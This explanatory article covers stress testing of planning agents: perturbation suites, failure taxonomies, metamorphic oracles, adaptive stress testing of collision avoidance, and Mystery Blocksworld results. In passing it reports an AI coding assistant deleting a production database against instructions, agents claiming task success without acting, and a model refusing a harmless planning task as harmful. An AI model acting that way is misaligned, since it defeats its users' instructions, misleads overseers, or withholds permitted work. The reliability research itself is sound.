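# Stress testing planning agents: perturbation suites, failure taxonomies and what they show about reliability

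## Planning agents, disturbances and failures

A planning agent is a system that works towards a goal by choosing a sequence of actions, carrying them out, observing what happens and revising its plan. Such agents now usually run on a language model, a program that generates text in response to text, with tools attached for tasks such as booking a flight, editing a file or querying a database. Developers commonly grade an agent by the share of tasks it completes on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In a stress test, the tester also changes the agent's instructions, information, tools or surroundings in a controlled way, runs the tasks again, and records how much the score falls and how the agent fails. Researchers call each change a perturbation.

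Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an agent that always fails on the same few tasks can have the same average success rate as one that fails at random. A user can plan around only the first. They also recall that the software company Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. They take their remedy from aviation and nuclear power, where certification requires a system to degrade predictably under stress.

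### A delivery from Paris to London

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2026), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, explain automated planning with a truck that takes a package from Paris to London. Planning researchers write such problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which splits them into two files. The domain file defines the types of object, the relations between them and the available actions. The task file lists the particular objects, the initial state and the goal. With two Channel ports added, and the sea crossing counted as a road, the core of the problem looks like this:

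```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?t ?from ?to)
  :precondition (and (truck ?t) (at ?t ?from) (road ?from ?to))
  :effect (and (not (at ?t ?from)) (at ?t ?to)))

(:objects truck1 parcel paris calais dunkirk london)
(:init (truck truck1) (package parcel)
       (at truck1 paris) (at parcel paris)
       (road paris calais) (road calais london)
       (road calais dunkirk) (road dunkirk london))
(:goal (at parcel london))
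```

A precondition is what must hold before an action, and an effect is what the action changes. The condition that `?t` be a truck prevents the drive action from being applied to the parcel. Loading requires the truck and the parcel to be in the same city and moves the parcel from the city into the truck; unloading does the reverse. A planner is a program that finds a sequence of actions leading from the initial state to the goal. Here it might return four actions: load in Paris, drive to Calais, drive to London, unload. A plan that takes the longer route through Dunkirk is also valid.

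A plan validator can check either answer mechanically. It starts from the initial state, tests each action's preconditions and applies its effects in turn, then checks whether the final state meets the goal. Corrêa and colleagues gave a language model credit only for plans that the validator VAL accepted.

A customer would describe the job in everyday language: "Please get the parcel at our Paris depot to the London office by truck." An agent that receives this request has tools for looking up the parcel, loading, driving and unloading. The model only writes text, including the tool calls. The software around it, called the harness, passes it the request and the tool descriptions, runs its calls, returns the results and handles errors. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes harnesses as coordinating memory, tools and interaction with the environment. The trajectory is the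 full record of one run, with its messages, calls, results and final state.

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025), a benchmark for tool-using agents, defines such a task as four parts, (*d*, *S*₀, *T*, *v*): a description in ordinary language, an initial state, a set of tools, and a verifier that compares the initial and final states and returns success or failure. Both *d* and *v* specify the goal, but the agent works from *d*. If the customer wrote "the London office" and the verifier expects a warehouse at Heathrow, a sensible run counts as a failure.

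### Four ways to disturb it

| Change | What the tester alters | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Rename every symbol, so that `drive` becomes `xq7` | The text of the problem | Find the same plan under new names |
| Reword the request | The text of the request | Deliver as before |
| Close the Calais–London road while the truck is in Calais | The world | Reroute through Dunkirk |
| Make the loading tool return "loaded" while the parcel stays on the dock | The behaviour of a tool | Check the cargo and load again |

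Renaming and rewording are input perturbations because they change what the agent reads but not the roads, the truck or the parcel. The road closure and the false loading report change what the agent acts on, so they are environment perturbations.

Renaming can be a change to the input or to the environment. In one test, *RubricRefine* (2026), a study of tool-using agents, changes only the input by replacing every parameter name in the tool documentation with `arg0`, `arg1` and so on, while leaving the tools, the correct answers and the scoring program unchanged. Rabanser and colleagues instead count renamed tool parameters as a change to the environment, along with reordered data fields and new date formats. That is also reasonable if the tool now expects the new names. A PDDL problem keeps its structure when every symbol is consistently renamed, and Corrêa and colleagues note that this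 doesn't affect classical planners, which don't use the meanings of words. It may affect a language model that was relying on the ordinary meaning of a word such as "drive".

Under all four changes in the table, the correct outcome is still a parcel in London, although the closure requires a different sequence of actions. Small alterations to the same tests would change the correct outcome. If the tester also closes the Dunkirk–London road, no plan reaches London, and the best the agent can do is to say so and report where the parcel is. A scoring rule that still requires a parcel in London would then fail an agent that honestly reports the problem as well as a careless one. The correct outcome would also change in the false loading report test if a second attempt at loading could not work, because delivery would then be impossible.

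Missing information falls between the two cases. If the tester removes "London" from the request, the parcel should still go to London, but the agent now has to ask where to send it. In a task about a corporate acquisition, Xu and colleagues removed a figure needed for the calculation. The correct answer stayed at 5,871.6 million dollars, but they had to add a scoring condition requiring the agent to request the figure before a simulated user supplies it.

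### From fault to failure

Computer engineers had terms for failures and their causes well before language models could use tools. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error, which implies that somebody has to decide where the cause lies.

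In the delivery, a bug in the loading tool is a fault. It produces an error, a record that wrongly shows the parcel on the truck. When the tool returns "loaded" because of that record, the tool has failed. The agent depends on the tool, so the tool's failure is an external fault for the agent. It puts a false statement into the text the model works from, which is another error, and if nothing corrects it, the truck arrives empty and the delivery fails. This is a silent fault because the tool gave no warning; an error message would have made it explicit. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) apply the same vocabulary to agents whose tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between models and tools. They introduce faults at the point where the tool's answer passes to the agent, rather than inside the tool.

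Many errors never become failures. According to Avižienis and colleagues, redundancy may stop an error from spreading, or the system may overwrite the incorrect part of its state or never use it. For example, an agent that wrongly records the truck as "loaded" can correct the record by looking inside before leaving Paris. A fault may also stay dormant. In 55 of the 450 runs that Iannillo and colleagues carried out with fault injection switched on, no fault fired, in some cases because the agent never called a tool. Excluding those 55 runs increases the measured fall in the task-completion score from 60% to 67%. A success under fault injection can therefore mean that the agent recovered or that nothing happened to it, and one has to read the trajectory to tell which.

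Rewording fits the chain differently. If the agent sends the truck to the wrong city because a customer phrased a request unusually, the more natural reading is that the phrasing activated a fault already in the agent rather than introducing one.

### Deciding whether a run succeeded

To count failures, a tester needs an oracle, which is a rule or program that decides whether a run succeeded. Often none exists, or obtaining and applying one would take too many resources. *Test Adequacy for Metamorphic Testing* (2024) defines this as the oracle problem in software testing. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) illustrates it with a program that finds shortest paths. On a large map, anyone can check that each leg of a proposed route from Paris to London is a real road, but checking that no shorter route exists is as hard as finding the shortest route.

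Their way round it is to run the program again on a related input. If every road runs in both directions at the same length, the shortest distance from London to Paris must equal the shortest distance from Paris to London. When the two answers differ, at least one is wrong, and the tester has found this out without knowing the true distance. A rule of this kind is a metamorphic relation. *Gimitest* (2026), which describes a tool for testing agents trained by reward, states it for a program *P* and any two inputs *x* and *y*:

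*r*ᵢ(*x*, *y*) ⇒ *r*ₒ(*P*(*x*), *P*(*y*))

Whenever the inputs are related by *r*ᵢ, the outputs must be related by *r*ₒ, which need not be equality. For example, closing a road can lengthen the shortest route or leave it unchanged, but it can't shorten it, so a program that returns a shorter route after a closure has a bug.

Satisfying a metamorphic relation is necessary for correctness but not sufficient. An agent that ignores every request and leaves the truck parked in Paris behaves the same however the request is worded, so it passes a test that only compares its behavior on the original and reworded requests.

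Gupta applies the idea to agents by comparing end states, so it doesn't matter whether the truck went through Calais or Dunkirk, or how the agent worded its final message. The formula requires the verifier to return the same verdict for both end states, so Gupta already has an oracle. The metamorphic relation justifies applying the original verifier to the reworded task, which saves writing a new one for every phrasing.

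How much we can trust the resulting scores depends on the oracle. VAL is sound, meaning it accepts only plans that reach the goal under the rules as written, and it gives the same verdict each time it checks the same plan. The nearest equivalent for an agent is a program that inspects the final state. In ReliabilityBench's travel tasks, the verifier checks whether the reservation is confirmed and has the right passenger's name. For the delivery, a verifier would check the parcel's location.

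Other testers use a language model to grade the run. To reduce the effect of unstable judgements, Iannillo and colleagues had their judge model score each completed run five times, with the grading criteria in random order, and reported the median. Repetition does not help if the judge consistently scores plausible answers too high. In 27 of their 450 runs with fault injection on, the judge gave at least 4 out of 10 for fulfilling the task but less than 2 for appropriate use of tools, and in 17 of those 27 the agent had called no tools. In the delivery example, the agent would be reporting that the parcel had arrived when it was still on the dock in Paris. The judge did give low scores for tool use, but a single overall grade would have hidden them.

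A validator checks a plan only against the world as the files describe it. If the domain file omits a height limit at the port, VAL will accept a plan that strands a tall truck in Calais. Some tasks, such as writing a legal memorandum, leave no final state that a simple program could check, so a human or model judge may be the only practical oracle.

### Measuring the loss

Let *C* be an agent's score on the unperturbed ("clean") tasks and *P* its score on the perturbed ones. The relative degradation is

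100(*C* − *P*)/*C*

which is the percentage of the clean score that the perturbation takes away. Suppose one agent completes 80 of 100 deliveries in normal conditions and 60 with road closures, while another falls from 40 to 20. Both lose 20 points. The relative degradation is 25% for the stronger agent and 50% for the weaker one, which has lost half of what it could do.

Xu and colleagues report a very similar pair of results on Toolathlon, a benchmark of office-style software tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 32.0 to 24.1 and Hunyuan-3-High from 16.0 to 8.3. These losses were 7.9 and 7.7 points, or 24.7% and 48.1% of the models' clean scores. They divide by *C* because a model with a low clean score has few points to lose and would otherwise look robust. Rabanser and colleagues use the ratio *P*/*C*, capped at 1, which gives the share of the clean score kept instead of the share lost, but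 the cap hides any case in which the perturbed score is higher.

Relative degradation is sensitive to small changes when the clean score is low, because it is calculated by dividing by that score. The clean Toolathlon score rests on 25 tasks with one run each, so Hunyuan-3-High's 16.0 means it completed four tasks. With the same perturbed score, its relative degradation would have been about 59% if it had completed one more clean task and about 31% if it had completed one fewer. A difference of one task is quite possible, since a language model can succeed at a task on one run and fail at it on the next. Pass^k, the probability that all of *k* independent runs succeed, measures that kind of inconsistency. Relative degradation should therefore be reported with the clean score and the number of points lost.

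### What was done to the agent and what the agent did wrong

Papers on stress testing contain two kinds of classification that are easy to confuse. One, a taxonomy of perturbations, sorts what the tester did to the agent. Xu and colleagues build theirs from four targets: the user's request, the written procedures, the context carried over from earlier interaction, and the description of the tools. The tester can remove information from each target, add irrelevant information or make the information incorrect, which yields twelve families of perturbation. Because the tester chooses the perturbation, the label on a test case is certain before the run begins.

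A failure taxonomy classifies what the agent did wrong, which someone has to judge by reading the trajectory. Xu and colleagues assign one of six labels at the first observable error: the agent invented content, omitted a requirement, carried a corrupted value forward, abandoned the task, wrote defective code, or reached a judgement opposite to what the evidence supports.

Perturbations and failures do not match one to one. After the same false loading report, one agent may repeat "loaded" in its final message to the customer, which is a corrupted value carried forward. Another may find the truck empty in London and give up, and a third may make up a receipt number. Agents also omit requirements without any perturbation. A developer can learn from a score broken down by perturbation that missing information lowers the agent's score more than any other change, but not whether the agent guessed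 a city or stopped without asking for one. Those two failures need different repairs.

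## Searching simulators for planner failures, 2000 to 2026

In May 1999 NASA let an AI agent control a spacecraft for the first time. Remote Agent ran on board Deep Space 1, and nobody on the ground could inspect its plans before it carried them out. In *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner*, Smith, Feather and Muscettola (2000) describe how they tested its planner beforehand. They checked whether the planner ran out of time before finding a plan, and whether the plans it returned broke the spacecraft's requirements. To catch plans that broke them, they wrote the requirements in formal logic, had spacecraft engineers check English versions, and used a program to check every plan against the formal versions.

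The hard part was choosing the inputs. Smith and colleagues described each input by 20 parameters, such as the direction the spacecraft was pointing, the state of its camera and the time it needed for a turn. They picked a few values for each parameter, largely by intuition. With only three values apiece, 20 parameters already have about 3.5 billion combinations, and a round of testing took nearly six weeks of work for 289 cases. (The sets they list add up to 267.)

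Their first set of cases used all-pairs testing, in which any two values of two different parameters must occur together in at least one case, unless the combination is impossible. A single case with 20 parameters covers 190 pairs, so 126 cases were enough. But each case differed from a normal input in many ways, so when one failed it was hard to say why. They therefore built a second set of 119 cases by starting from an input known to produce a valid plan and changing one parameter at a time, which made the changed parameter the likely cause of any failure.

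The one-change cases found 104 bugs and the all-pairs cases another 25. Other tests and chance discoveries during development turned up 64 more. One bug discovered by chance depended on three values at once: the start-up time of the ion engine, the time until the next navigation pictures, and the length of the turn towards the first asteroid. All-pairs testing, which only guarantees coverage of two values at a time, missed this bug.

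The planner had no faults in flight, but other parts of the software apparently did. The reporter John McHale quotes Muscettola on a bug that appeared during the flight after about 3,000 runs on Earth without it. Smith and colleagues say they had no measure of how much of the planner's behaviour their test cases covered and could give no objective figure for its reliability.

### Letting an adversary choose the disturbances

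Smith and colleagues chose their test cases in advance. A search can instead use the result of one run to choose the next, which matters more when problems build up over many time steps. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) set up such a search in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, using a simulator, the system under test inside it, and an adversary. At each step, the system observes its surroundings and acts, while the adversary picks a disturbance, such as a gust of wind or a swerve by another driver. The adversary is a learning program that receives a reward for each run and gradually learns which disturbances lead to higher rewards.

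If the adversary could pick anything, it would find failures at once and they would be useless. An oncoming car can always swerve into our lane at the last moment, and no planner can prevent that crash. Lee and colleagues therefore attach a probability *p*(*x* | *s*) to every disturbance *x* in every state *s* and look for the most likely path to a failure. With *E* as the set of failure states, the objective is to choose the disturbances *x*₀ to *x*ₙ that

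maximise *p*(*x*₀ | *s*₀) × *p*(*x*₁ | *s*₁) × … × *p*(*x*ₙ | *s*ₙ), subject to the final state lying in *E*.

A learning program needs this in the form of a reward that it can collect as it goes:

```
R(s, x) =  R_E            if the run has ended in a failure
           -d             if the run has ended without a failure
           log p(x | s)   at every earlier step
```

The bottom line of the formula penalizes improbable disturbances, because the logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the path with the highest sum also has the highest product. *R*_E is a fixed bonus for reaching a failure. The miss distance *d* measures how far the run was from failing, for example by the smallest gap between two aircraft. It lets the adversary distinguish a near miss from an uneventful run. A tester without such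 a measure can use a large constant penalty, but the search then has no guidance until it finds its first failure.

### Three steps by hand

Suppose an agent has planned the delivery from Paris to London in three legs, with two hours to spare, and does not replan on the way. On each leg the adversary chooses no delay (probability 0.9), a one-hour delay (0.09) or a three-hour delay (0.01). The delivery fails if the delays total three hours or more. Let *d* be how many more hours of delay would have caused a failure, and let *R*_E be 100.

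| Delays on the three legs | Probability | Sum of logs | Final reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none, none, none | 0.729 | −0.32 | −3 | −3.32 |
| 1 h, 1 h, none | 0.00729 | −4.92 | −1 | −5.92 |
| 1 h, 1 h, 1 h | 0.000729 | −7.22 | +100 | 92.78 |
| 3 h, none, none | 0.0081 | −4.82 | +100 | 95.18 |
| 3 h, 3 h, 3 h | 0.000001 | −13.82 | +100 | 86.18 |

Of the 27 possible paths, 20 fail. The best one for the adversary is a single three-hour delay, on any leg, with nothing else going wrong. A tester who stopped at the first failure might have found three long delays in a row, but that would happen once in a million trips, and the developer would learn very little from it.

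If the bonus *R*_E were 0, the single long delay would total −4.82 and the trip without delays −3.32, so the adversary would do best by not delaying the truck.

The most likely failure also depends on the probabilities the tester assumed. Suppose the tester lowers the probability of a long delay to 0.0005 and raises the probability of no delay to match. A failure from a single long delay then has a probability of about 0.0004, so three short delays, still at 0.0007, become the most likely failure. A developer who believed these numbers would leave more slack in the timetable instead of looking for a way round a blocked port, even though the agent is the same.

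The search also does not estimate how often the agent fails. In the original example, the most likely failing path has a probability of 0.8%, but the probabilities of all 20 failing paths total about 3%.

### How the search works

Anyone can list 27 paths. With 50 time steps and disturbances that vary continuously, such as the rate at which a pilot turns, listing them is hopeless. Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of the disturbances tried so far and runs the simulator again and again from the start. In each run it follows the tree downwards. At a state *s* that it has visited *N*(*s*) times, it takes the disturbance *x* with the highest value of

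*Q*(*s*, *x*) + *c* √( log *N*(*s*) / *N*(*s*, *x*) )

where *Q* is the average reward that followed *x* in earlier runs, *N*(*s*, *x*) is the number of times the search has tried *x* there, and *c* sets how much it explores. When the run leaves the tree, the search adds one new state and draws the remaining disturbances at random from their assumed probabilities. It then updates the averages along the path and remembers the best path seen so far.

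In the delivery example, suppose the first three runs each try a different one of the three delays on the first leg and by chance draw no delays afterwards. Their totals are −3.32, −4.62 and 95.18. Each option has been tried once, so the second term is the same for all three, and the next run starts with the three-hour delay, which has the highest total. The second term grows slowly for options that aren't being tried, so the search will occasionally return to them.

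When disturbances are continuous, the search also needs a limit on adding new ones, or it would try a different one every time and never learn whether any were good. It can add a new disturbance at a state only while the number already there is below *k N*(*s*)^α, where *N*(*s*) is the number of visits to that state. Lee and colleagues used *k* = 0.5 and α = 0.85 for two aircraft, which allows about 25 disturbances at a state after 100 visits.

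An adversarial search doesn't need access to the simulator's internal state. Lee and colleagues received the software they tested as a compiled program that hid its internal state, so their search chose seeds for the simulator's random number generator instead of choosing the disturbances directly. The same seeds always reproduce the same run, so the search can return to any earlier point by replaying them.

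When the simulator's state is visible, deep reinforcement learning is an alternative. A neural network takes in the state and proposes a disturbance, and training makes disturbances followed by high rewards more probable. Lee and colleagues note that Koren and others used this version on autonomous cars in 2018.

### Near collisions in simulated airspace

The software was a prototype of ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to replace TCAS, the collision-avoidance system then on large airliners. Both systems watch nearby aircraft and, shortly before a possible collision, instruct the pilot to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed. Lee and colleagues counted a run as a failure if two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. For two-aircraft encounters, they took the starting positions and the probabilities of the pilots' manoeuvres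 from a statistical model of American radar data. The adversary controlled how the pilots flew until an instruction arrived. The pilots obeyed the first instruction after five seconds and later ones after three.

The search found a near collision in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft, using 2,000 runs for each, and in 25 of 100 encounters between three. Plain random sampling found none in the same computing time. Lee and colleagues deliberately chose starting positions that were likely to lead to trouble, so these proportions are not accident rates. When the search found no near collision in an encounter, that doesn't show that none was possible, because the search may have missed it.

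In several of the failures, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the pilot's five-second delay, so a pilot told to climb began climbing from below the other aircraft. In one encounter between three aircraft, a coordination mechanism designed for pairs sent conflicting messages to all three, and all three got the same instruction. The ACAS X developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

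Other failures reveal more about the simulator than about ACAS X. In some simulated encounters, a pilot flying level suddenly accelerated towards another aircraft as it passed. Lee and colleagues think this is even rarer than their model implied, because real pilots get an earlier alert about nearby traffic, which the simulator left out. If ACAS X intervened earlier, it would catch some of these cases but give everyone else more unnecessary alerts. To decide whether that is worthwhile, a designer has to know how probable the manoeuvre is, and the model overestimated that probability.

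They also used a differential version, which runs two simulators side by side on the same seeds to find cases where one system fails and the other does not. The adversary earns *R*_E when the tested system fails and loses *R*_E when the baseline fails, and the two systems' miss distances also count with opposite signs. They searched from 2,700 starting positions, kept the ten best paths for each, and found 28 paths on which ACAS X had a near collision and TCAS did not. The reverse search found 39 paths on which only TCAS had one. Much larger random simulations also favored ACAS X, which reduced the probability of a near collision by between 17% and 54%. In some of the 28 cases, TCAS had warned the pilots earlier. ACAS X tends to warn late, which avoids many needless alerts but occasionally leaves too little time.

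### Failures that another policy would have avoided

If TCAS succeeds in an encounter where ACAS X fails, that is good evidence that the failure was avoidable. It isn't proof, because the same seeds can produce different disturbances once the two systems act differently. The ordinary version of the search has no such check. In *Debugging a Policy*, Steinmetz, Fišer and colleagues (2022) criticise it and similar methods for this omission, arguing that a system is not to blame for a failure that no decision could have prevented.

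They study policies, which are functions that take the current state and return the next action, here by means of a neural network. Let *V*^π(*s*) be the value that policy π achieves from state *s*, and *V**(*s*) the best value that any policy could achieve from there. The state *s* is a bug in π if

|*V*^π(*s*) − *V**(*s*)| > 0.

In the simplest case, the value is 1 if the policy reaches the goal and 0 if it doesn't. If both roads into London are closed, no policy can reach the goal, so both values are 0 and there is no bug. If only the road from Calais is closed, a policy that parks the truck in Calais scores 0 when the route through Dunkirk would have scored 1, which is a bug. The value can also be the cost of the plan, in which case a needlessly long route is a bug too.

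The definition applies to states because a single action can look correct even when the policy fails. Suppose a truck must reach London, and there are roads in both directions between Calais and Dunkirk and a road from each to London. A policy that drives from Calais to Dunkirk and from Dunkirk to Calais never gets the truck to London, although each move could be part of a successful plan.

Confirming a bug requires some knowledge of *V**, the value of the best plan from a state, but computing *V** means solving the planning problem, which the policy was supposed to make unnecessary. Steinmetz and colleagues examined whether estimates that are easier to compute could replace *V** and found that they mostly could not. For example, the straight-line distance from Paris to London is a lower limit on the length of any route, but a truck that drives further may still have taken the shortest available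 road. Only an actual plan that does better confirms the bug. Their oracles therefore confirm some bugs and miss others. One oracle tries every sequence of up to two actions from a state, then runs the policy from each resulting state. If the policy reaches the goal from any of these but failed from the original state, the original state is a bug.

They tested neural policies in ten standard planning domains, on problems that the policies already solved. They reached new states by random walks of up to five actions, some of them biased towards states from which the policy needed many steps. The Scanalyzer policy had solved all 50 benchmark problems, but 4% of the states reached by unbiased walks were avoidable failures, as were 28.5% of those reached by biased walks. The Gripper policy did well when judged by whether it reached the goal, which it did from every test state, but poorly when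 judged by plan length, because the oracles found a shorter plan for about 90% of those states.

In *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022) use a metamorphic relation to find bugs without knowing *V**. If a policy drives safely through heavy traffic but crashes after the tester removes one of the cars, the crash was avoidable, because the same driving decisions would still have worked. The tester only has to know which of two situations is easier. They tried this in games that involved driving on a two-lane highway, landing a spacecraft on the moon, and walking on two legs over rough ground. In the highway game, where they could also compute the exact answer, the relation identified an average of 71.2 out of 79.8 bugs per experiment.

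Those figures count a failure as a bug if some other policy would have succeeded under the same random events. This is slightly unfair to the policy being tested, since the other policy may have succeeded only because of a lane change that nobody could have known was necessary. Eniser and colleagues checked the reported bugs by running the tested policy 50 times from the states concerned, and confirmed 98% of those in the moon-landing game.

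At least half of the failures in the moon-landing game were unavoidable. Driving simulations gave a similar result. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020) sorts the failures from 15,000 simulation tests into those that a change to the particular planner would have prevented, those that only a more general change to the car's driving would have prevented, and those that nothing would have prevented. Changing the particular planner would have prevented around half. A team that treated every crash as a defect in its planner would have spent much of its time on crashes it could not prevent by changing that planner.

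This line of work doesn't account for how likely a failure is. A random walk can end in a state that no real truck would reach, and a bug there counts as much as one on a busy route. Adaptive stress testing has the opposite weakness, because it looks for likely failures without checking whether another policy would have avoided them. The two could naturally be combined in one search for the most likely failure that some other policy would have avoided. The differential version by Lee and colleagues already comes close to this when the baseline is good.

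Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computation that oracles need or to extend them to new settings. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) derives the easier and harder states automatically and finds bugs much faster than oracles that have to search for a better plan. *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues) applies the approach to safety where actions have uncertain outcomes, and *Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing* (Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann) returns to the design of oracles for classical planning. In *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (2025), a search planner attempts the same task as the agent. If it finds a plan, the task was solvable, but the task may be solvable even if it finds none,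 because the search only goes to a limited depth.

*ProbeAgent* (2026) tests agents that use tools, and each test includes a reference solution. In its example, an agent computes a total but stops without saving the report it was supposed to deliver. New tests also require the agent to deliver a result after obtaining it, but change the rest of the task to see whether the agent repeats the omission.

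### Language-model planners with unreliable sensors

A language model that drives a car in a simulator gets its view of the road as text. *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations* (Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues, 2025; last revised January 2026) uses adaptive stress testing to search for versions of that text that cause problems. Some versions change the presentation but keep roughly the same meaning, for example by reordering details or by including or omitting worked examples in the prompt. Others imitate failing equipment by changing which sensors the planner can access and adding noise to their readings.

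Chakraborty and colleagues first perturbed sensor settings and prompt phrasing by hand in a driving environment with several vehicles. Both kinds of perturbation led language models to produce unsafe or unfounded output. Covering every combination by hand across several scenarios was infeasible, a problem Smith and colleagues also had with their 20 parameters, so Chakraborty and colleagues turned to Monte Carlo tree search. For each scenario, the search builds a tree of perturbed prompts and looks for combinations of sensor settings and phrasing under which the model becomes highly uncertain or crashes the car. They propose that developers build such trees before deployment to learn which conditions might cause failures at run time.

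The assumed probabilities are harder to justify for prompts than for aircraft. An engineer can use maintenance records to estimate how often a sensor drops out, but there is no comparable record for the order in which a prompt lists the other cars, and the developer can keep that order constant. If an odd phrasing causes a failure, the developer has reason to change the prompt template, but failures caused by a noisy sensor will recur whatever the template.

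High uncertainty is also weaker evidence of failure than a crash. A planner may have high uncertainty about which of two safe lanes to take, or none as it drives into the car ahead. Uncertainty can serve as a warning or guide the search, as miss distance does, but it can't replace a count of failures.

It is also harder to tell whether a crash was avoidable. Steinmetz and colleagues assume that a policy sees the true state. If a sensor fault removes the car ahead from the text description, a policy that sees the true state would brake, so by that standard the crash is a bug. But a planner that receives only the faulty description has no particular reason to brake. A fair test would compare it with the best policy that receives the same description. That policy might slow down whenever a sensor stops reporting, but if the description gives no sign that anything is missing, even the best policy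 may hit the car.

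## Renaming the symbols of a planning problem, 2022 to 2026

A reworded prompt keeps its meaning only roughly, so one can always wonder whether the rewording made the task harder. A planning problem in PDDL allows a stricter test. The tester replaces the name of every action, predicate and object, using the same replacement wherever a name occurs. (A predicate is a property or relation, such as `truck` or `road`.) In the delivery from Paris to London, for example, `drive` could become `xq7`, `at` could become `k9` and `london` could become `r2`. With every other name replaced as well, the core of the problem would look like this:

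```
(:action xq7
  :parameters (?a ?b ?c)
  :precondition (and (m4 ?a) (k9 ?a ?b) (z2 ?b ?c))
  :effect (and (not (k9 ?a ?b)) (k9 ?a ?c)))

(:objects f1 g8 h3 j6 n5 r2)
(:init (m4 f1) (p8 g8)
       (k9 f1 h3) (k9 g8 h3)
       (z2 h3 j6) (z2 j6 r2)
       (z2 j6 n5) (z2 n5 r2))
(:goal (k9 g8 r2))
```

The plan carries over name by name:

```
(load parcel truck1 paris)       (w5 g8 f1 h3)
(drive truck1 paris calais)      (xq7 f1 h3 j6)
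(drive truck1 calais london)     (xq7 f1 j6 r2)
(unload parcel truck1 london)    (b1 g8 f1 r2)
```

Renaming gives a metamorphic relation. If ρ is the renaming, the actions *a*₁ … *a*ₙ solve a problem *P* exactly when ρ(*a*₁) … ρ(*a*ₙ) solve ρ(*P*). Apart from the names, the same preconditions hold and the same effects follow at each step, so the two plans pass through corresponding states. The renaming has to be one-to-one, because giving Calais and Dunkirk the same new name would merge them into one city and change the problem.

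Since renaming makes no difference to a classical planner, a language model that does worse on the renamed version was getting some help from the names.

### Mystery Blocksworld

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) brought this test to language models. At the time, most claims about planning by language models rested on common-sense tasks, where it is hard to tell whether a model is planning or recalling a similar plan from its training text. PlanBench takes its problems from Blocksworld and Logistics, two domains of the International Planning Competition, and a validator checks the answers. It has eight kinds of test. The first asks only for a valid plan, and most of the later dispute has been about it. The others include finding an optimal plan, checking a given plan and replanning after an unexpected change.

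In Blocksworld, a hand rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. It can pick up a block from the table, put it down, stack it on another block or unstack it. In one sample problem, the orange block had to end up on the red one. GPT-4 took six steps when four were enough, because it first moved the red block to the table unnecessarily. The plan still counted as a success because plans only had to be valid.

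Mystery Blocksworld is Blocksworld with misleading names for its actions and predicates. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) lists 20 ways to rename them. In the first, the four actions are called attack, succumb, overcome and feast, and the predicates include planet, province, harmony, craves and pain. Another uses random strings such as "tltezi", and another uses invented words such as "grample".

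Random strings remove the hints in a problem's original names, while misleading words may also add false ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro rejected Mystery Blocksworld as harmful without attempting it, perhaps because of words like "attack" and "pain". This refusal is not evidence about its ability to plan.

### Planning or retrieval

By September 2024 the ordinary version had become fairly manageable for the best language models, and the disguised version had not. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, compared them on 600 problems of three to five blocks, with these results when the prompt contained no worked example:

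| Model | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35.0% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 59.3% | 0% |
| LLaMA 3.1 405B | 62.6% | 0.8% |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% |

Even with a worked example, no ordinary language model solved as many as 5% of the disguised problems. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that these models plan by "approximate retrieval", meaning that they assemble a plan from text they have seen about similar situations, without working out which actions are possible and what those actions change.

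Their case is stronger than the table alone suggests, because they also tested whether the models could plan once they understood the strange vocabulary. The prompt included a translation back into ordinary Blocksworld. Language models are good at translating, and GPT-4 could solve about a third of the ordinary problems, so if it could combine the two abilities, it should have solved nearly as many of the disguised ones. It solved only 10%. A system that had learned a general procedure for planning should have done much better, especially on problems this small.

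Still, the translation result doesn't explain why GPT-4 failed to combine the two. It may have had no procedure for planning, or it may have had one but worked through too few intermediate steps before answering. The o1 result in the last row of the table makes the second explanation more plausible, because OpenAI had trained o1 to produce a long chain of reasoning before answering, and it solved more than half of the disguised problems.

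The Mystery Blocksworld names may have been in o1's training data. To check, Valmeekam and colleagues replaced them with random strings, and o1-preview's score fell to 37.3%. That is well above the earlier models' scores, but the further drop is hard to interpret because the researchers also changed the prompt from everyday English to PDDL, and they had previously found that ordinary language models do worse with PDDL. The average time per problem also rose, from 40 seconds on the ordinary version to 83 on Mystery Blocksworld and 111 on the random strings.

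They now described o1 as an approximate reasoner, but they had other objections unrelated to renaming. On 110 ordinary Blocksworld problems that needed at least 20 steps, o1-preview solved only 23.6%. When they made the goal impossible in 100 problems, it identified 27 as impossible and produced a full, necessarily wrong plan for 54. Running o1-preview cost about 42 dollars per hundred problems, against less than 2 dollars for GPT-4. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 600 problems in about a quarter of a second each on a personal computer, and its plans are guaranteed to be correct.

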